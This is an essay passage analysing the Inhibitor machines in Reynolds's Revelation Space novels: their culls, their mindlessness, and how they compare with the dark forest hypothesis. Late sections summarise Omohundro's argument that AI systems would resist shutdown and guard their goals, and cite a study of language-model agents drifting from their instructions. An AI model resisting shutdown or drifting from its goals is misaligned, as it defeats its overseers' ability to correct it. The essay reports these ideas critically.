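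Both models are about probes that prey on other probes, and neither includes a civilization, but they help show how the Inhibitors differ. Forgan's predators run short of food as prey becomes scarce, which gives the prey a chance to recover. The Inhibitors don't live off the species they kill, so they can exterminate one and stay at full strength. Chen and colleagues' result points to a bigger problem for the Inhibitors. An Inhibitor that stopped culling and only copied itself might well outbreed the rest, and the others would have to hunt it down.

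### The dark forest

Readers often compare the Inhibitors with the dark forest hypothesis, which takes its name from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). In Liu's version, every civilization wants above all to survive and competes with the others for a limited amount of matter. None can be sure what another intends, and a weak neighbour might overtake a strong one through a sudden technological advance. The safest course is to destroy any civilization that reveals its position, so sensible civilizations keep quiet.

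SFcrowsnest calls Reynolds's solution "Dark-Forest-adjacent" and notes that it predates Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest*. Matthew S. Williams, in the podcast *Voices of the Future*, wonders whether Reynolds's wolves influenced Liu, but his only evidence is the resemblance.

The dark forest hypothesis and Reynolds's culling machines make different predictions about how many civilizations are still alive. A dark forest could contain any number of civilizations that listen without transmitting, whereas most civilizations in Reynolds's galaxy are dead. The dark forest also requires many civilizations to decide independently to attack first, while Reynolds needs only one set of machines. In a dark forest, a civilization is destroyed because it broadcasts. In Inhibitor Phase, the people of Sun Hollow have to keep radio silence only because the machines are already culling humanity.

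Williams points out that a few very old species in the series have survived by hiding, and for them the galaxy is much like Liu's.

### What would count as evidence

Silence alone isn't evidence for the Inhibitors over an empty galaxy, because we would expect silence in either case. An empty galaxy is also the simpler explanation, since it doesn't require machines that have worked for a billion years.

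Ruins would be better evidence, though nobody can look for them around other stars yet. The SF Encyclopedia describes the galaxy of the novels as a "palimpsest" of dead civilizations. One dead civilization would prove little, because it might have destroyed itself. Several that died suddenly at the same stage of technology, hundreds of thousands of years apart, would be hard to explain without a common killer.

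A dormant machine in the Solar System would also be evidence of such machines, but the search for one has hardly begun. Kowald considers a large asteroid the best place for a probe to settle because it has plenty of material and weak gravity. NASA's Dawn spacecraft has visited the two largest bodies in the asteroid belt, Vesta and Ceres, and found nothing artificial. The bright spots on Ceres looked promising for a while but are probably ice and salt.

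Even if we found an alien machine, its purpose might be hard to determine. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that an advanced civilization would spread through small, tightly controlled machines that observe and preserve knowledge and life. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed has only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, and Ivliev estimates that such probes could fill the region within reach in some 10 million years. They would leave faint traces, such as small artefacts or signs of minor mining. An old machine on an asteroid might therefore be a harmless archive or a dormant Inhibitor, and disturbing it to find out could be unwise.

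Nobody has found such traces, so Ivliev infers that no old civilization of this kind arose close enough to reach the Solar System. He also reports Sergey Popov's 2026 proposal that civilizations which leave their big decisions to AI would see no good reason to expand across the galaxy. Either idea could explain the absence of visitors without any killing, although Popov's requires a great many civilizations to make the same choice.

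The clearest evidence against the Inhibitors would be a civilization that has lived around several stars for many thousands of years. A radio signal from a single planetary system would not be enough, because Reynolds's machines might have left the senders alone. If the senders had been transmitting for a very long time, however, the signal would count heavily against Brin's version, in which radio is fatal.

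Starship exhausts are also worth looking for. A large telescope could detect the million-tonne ship described earlier from 10 light years away if its exhaust shone in all directions as visible light. Regular traffic between two stars over centuries would mean that nothing nearby was enforcing the Inhibitors' rule. Humanity's survival can't settle the matter until humans have sent out a starship.

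## What kind of mind the Inhibitors have

*Inhibitor Phase* opens with a dream in which de Ruyter's stepdaughter is painting wolves on the school mural. In the text on BingeBooks, she tells him, "I know they're not really wolves". Unlike the animals they are nicknamed after, the Inhibitors in *Redemption Ark* don't hunt out of hunger, and for most of their existence they may not think either.

### Cubes and overseers

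The black cubes that boarded Galiana's ship can join into units for particular jobs. SciFi Mind calls the machines "semi-sentient". The early Wikipedia article on the Inhibitors describes machines that mostly have no awareness but assemble a thinking supervisor, called an overseer, when a cull needs one. The machines call themselves "post-intelligent".

That word implies that they once had intelligence and gave it up, which fits their ancestry. According to RJK's notes, the animals they descend from had "bicameral minds". The psychologist Julian Jaynes made the phrase famous in 1976 with his theory that early humans obeyed inner voices and were not conscious in the modern sense, though Reynolds may have meant only a brain in two parts.

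The Inhibitors' reasons for giving up thought have to be inferred from their own case for killing. They blame the Dawn War on rival thinking species, and a galaxy full of machines that could each make their own plans would create new rivals. They also spend most of their time waiting, which doesn't require thought, and a machine that sleeps between culls has no chance to reconsider its orders. The drawback is that the sleeping parts have to notice a new species before any intelligent part wakes up to deal with it.

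### The burning of Resurgam

*Redemption Ark* shows a cull from beginning to end. Resurgam has about 200,000 people, and its government, as Kara.Reviews notes, has banned all space travel. The machines first dismantle several rocky moons elsewhere in the system. They carry the material to Roc, a gas giant, and then harvest Roc as well. They use all this material to build a device that pierces the layers of Resurgam's star and exposes the core, where fusion takes place. The escaping radiation kills everything on the planet and reduces it to a cinder.

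The work takes long enough for Volyova and her ally Ana Khouri to organize an evacuation to the starship *Nostalgia for Infinity*. *The Grand Inquisitor* (Place, 2005), a master's thesis on the series, puts the number rescued at almost 100,000, though according to another account all but 40,000 escape. Volyova makes a last attack with some of the cache weapons, but Clavain later learns that it had no effect.

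The method uses far more energy than a mass extinction requires. Pulling apart a moon the size of the Earth's takes about 1.2 × 10²⁹ joules. An asteroid like the one that ended the dinosaurs, 10 kilometres across and moving at 20 kilometres per second, carries about 3 × 10²³ joules, so dismantling the moon takes some 400,000 times as much energy. But people in deep shelters, like the colonists of Sun Hollow who live inside solid rock, might survive an impact. Burning the planet makes sense if the machines want no survivors.

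### Without malice

Calling such machines cold conflates the claims that they bear no malice, that they are not conscious, and that no argument could change their goal. Any of these could be true without the others.

The Inhibitors' lack of malice is the easiest trait to establish. Nothing they do at Resurgam depends on the colonists' fear or pain, and they ask Clavain to stand down, which would be unnecessary if they only wanted him dead. They can still be horrifying up close. When they surround Khouri and her ally Thorn in a shuttle and enter their minds, neither can even scream. But in the passage that SciFi Mind quotes, Khouri senses that she and Thorn are both linked into an "information-gathering network", so the terror appears to be a side effect of collecting information.

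The character in *Redemption Ark* who does act from malice is a human, Skade, who is horribly mutilated when Clavain defects and spends much of the book trying to take revenge on him. De Ruyter tries to kill without malice. He reflects that his people are not "murderers by nature" and hopes that the passengers on the approaching ship went into hibernation unafraid, but his lack of hatred doesn't make the killing any less lethal.

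### Without consciousness

The series treats intelligence and consciousness as separate. According to SelfAwarePatterns, characters in the series recognize two levels of simulated person. An alpha-level simulation is made from a full scan of someone's brain and legally counts as that person. A beta-level simulation is reconstructed from what other people know about someone. It can converse enough like a human to pass the Turing test, but it has no legal rights because people do not believe it is conscious.

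A beta-level copy of Clavain reaches Resurgam by laser ahead of him and bargains with Volyova for the cache weapons. It argues persuasively, though she turns it down. If that copy feels nothing, an overseer could also plan the burning of a planet without feeling anything. The books leave more doubt about whether beta-levels feel than the laws of their fictional societies do. In one book, a beta-level pleads with an unsympathetic human to accept that she thinks and feels.

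The engineering at Resurgam would look the same whether or not the overseer experienced anything, so it can't settle the question. The conversation with Clavain isn't much better evidence, because the machines speak to him through Galiana's captured mind and some of the fluency may be hers.

If the machines are unaware while they wait, it is harder to say who is responsible for Resurgam. Their ancestors chose the policy about a billion years ago, and the overseer that carries it out exists because the cull requires it.

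### Beyond argument

The Inhibitors might still be open to persuasion, even though Clavain's refusal changes nothing. He disputes the facts of the coming collision, and an agent can change its mind about facts without changing its goal. If the Inhibitors want life to survive the collision, proof that it would do life little harm should make them stop killing. If they continued, either killing would have become their goal or none of them would be awake to follow the proof.

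Machines without awareness can't weigh evidence, however good it is. Their makers could have made them impossible to persuade simply by leaving them without awareness, even if they weren't stubborn.

De Ruyter does something similar to his own ship. When his missile fails, he orders the shuttle to ram the target and, in the sample on BingeBooks, gives up any power to cancel the order so that he can't back out if he loses his nerve. The target then blows up by itself. The shuttle's computer reports that it has no solution and asks whether to revoke the order, and he says yes, but the Inhibitors have no one outside themselves to ask.

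The Inhibitors can fail by their own standard. They aim to hold life back without ending it, so wiping out all life in a system is a failure, whereas a malicious machine would count Resurgam as a success. Having such a standard doesn't require consciousness, since a thermostat also registers that a room is too cold. But it gives an opponent a starting point for argument, because the opponent could accept the machines' aim and show them that they are defeating it.

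### Are they drifting or wearing out?

As the Inhibitors wore out, they became more brutal and slower to notice new civilizations. The delay could explain the brutality. A species spreading at 1% of the speed of light would reach every star within 10 light years in 1,000 years, or about a dozen stars at the density near the Sun. In 10,000 years, it would reach about 12,000 stars within 100 light years. The extra 9,000 years is short compared with the machines' age, but it would make the cull a thousand times larger.

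The two best-known culls fit this pattern. The Amarantin died when they had barely reached space, whereas humans had been settling other planetary systems for centuries before the machines attacked them. This difference is only weak evidence of decline, because the Amarantin had a trap in their own system and most humans lived far from one.

The Inhibitors may have become more brutal because they are pursuing the same goal less competently, as Clavain suspects. Another possible explanation is goal drift, a gradual change in what a system pursues or how it pursues it. To tell the two apart, one could look for a case where the machines ignored a milder method that was still available.

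Resurgam may be such a case. The colony had banned space travel and had access to only one working starship. Destroying that ship would have been enough to confine the colonists, but the machines burned the planet. Other humans might have come for the colonists eventually, and Clavain does arrive with another ship before the end, but the Inhibitors could have dealt with those ships too, as their milder predecessors apparently did. The most likely reading is that the Inhibitors' purpose has stayed the same, but their method has drifted from containment to extermination because of late detection.

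In the passage that Place quotes from the first novel, *Revelation Space*, the makers set out to disturb the conditions that could lead to intelligent life "ever arising again", with no end date. In *Redemption Ark*, the plan is temporary. A reader could take this to mean that a billion-year-old goal softened, but a simpler explanation is that Reynolds had thought of a better reason for the culling by the time he wrote the later book.

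### Any goal, and the usual means

Two ideas from the theory of artificial intelligence help describe the Inhibitors' kind of mind, although both came after *Redemption Ark*. One is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at choosing means to ends. One of his examples is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis leaves open which goals are likely.

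Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, guard their goals against change, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present unless explicitly counteracted. Without special precautions, even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games when it is off.

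The Inhibitors have the skill to open up a star, but it has not made them kinder. They take moons and a gas giant for raw material without regard to who lives nearby. They kill as a means to an end, as Kara.Reviews recognizes in calling them a "proactive reaction to a foreseen threat". The *Publishers Weekly* review of *Redemption Ark* describes them as existing "to destroy all biological intelligence", which treats the means as the end and makes them much less interesting.

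Omohundro would expect machines with a deadline three billion years away to spend the time getting better at their work, but the Inhibitors switch off their own intelligence and get worse at it. One possible explanation is that the drives conflict. A machine that grows cleverer might reinterpret its goal or turn against its fellows, so the makers could have limited the machines' intelligence to protect the goal. The decline would then be a side effect, since sleeping machines are less able to notice that they are failing and repair themselves.

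The Inhibitors' wish to preserve life is consistent with Bostrom's thesis, which allows benevolent goals as well as silly ones. But it sets them apart from his examples, in which the danger comes from a goal that disregards people. Most people would share the Inhibitors' final aim. The danger comes from their beliefs about the collision and the lack of any limit on how they may act on those beliefs.

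The Inhibitors are their makers' heirs. They did not rebel, because no makers remained outside the machines to lose control of them. But by giving up awareness, they have stopped being the kind of life they mean to save.

### The greenfly

The greenfly are closer to the sand-counting machine. They turn whole planetary systems into shells of rubble that can support life, and RJK notes that they do this "regardless of the wishes of their inhabitants". Making habitats is a good task, but the greenfly do it on worlds where people already live, and they have no stopping point.

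The Inhibitors kill so that life may survive, and they at least intend to stop once the galaxies have merged. The greenfly wreck inhabited worlds while making room for life. Neither hates anyone, but a person can try to reason with the Inhibitors, even if it fails, while there is no sign that the greenfly have a mind to reason with. RJK suggests that humans should make a deal with the Inhibitors to get rid of the greenfly, and thinks the machines would "probably be up for it".

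RJK also finds it odd that people who beat the Inhibitors cannot stop machines that seem fairly primitive by comparison. A head start might explain this, because anything that copies itself without limit, even something stupid, becomes harder to stop with every generation.

### Reynolds on artificial intelligence

Present-day AI systems can also drift from their goals, though over hours rather than ages. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave AI agents a goal and then pressured them towards competing ones. The best agent kept to its instructions almost perfectly through more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that such models process, but every model drifted to some degree. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach to that of the Inhibitors' makers. It gives the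 model reasons for its principles, and it puts human oversight first so that people can correct the model if its values turn out to be flawed, whereas nobody can correct the Inhibitors in that way.

Reynolds did not write the books to make a point of this kind. In a 2003 interview with Locus Online, the year after *Redemption Ark* came out, he said he was only "passively interested" in computers and the AI revolution, and that the subject "doesn't really engage me" as a writer. He has since described AI in his fiction as narrative ideas that produce stories and moral conflicts for the characters, with no deeper thinking behind them. That includes the different grades of consciousness in *Revelation Space*, which he did not base on any scholarly work. When three AI conferences invited him to speak in one year, he told them he knew no more than an amateur who reads popular science.

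His other remarks suggest a different source for the machines. He told Locus that he wanted some Lovecraftian horror in his space opera, and H. P. Lovecraft's monsters are mostly indifferent to human beings. He has also said that he enjoys stories in which the universe does things to people whether they are good or bad, and they can't petition it and have to live with the consequences.
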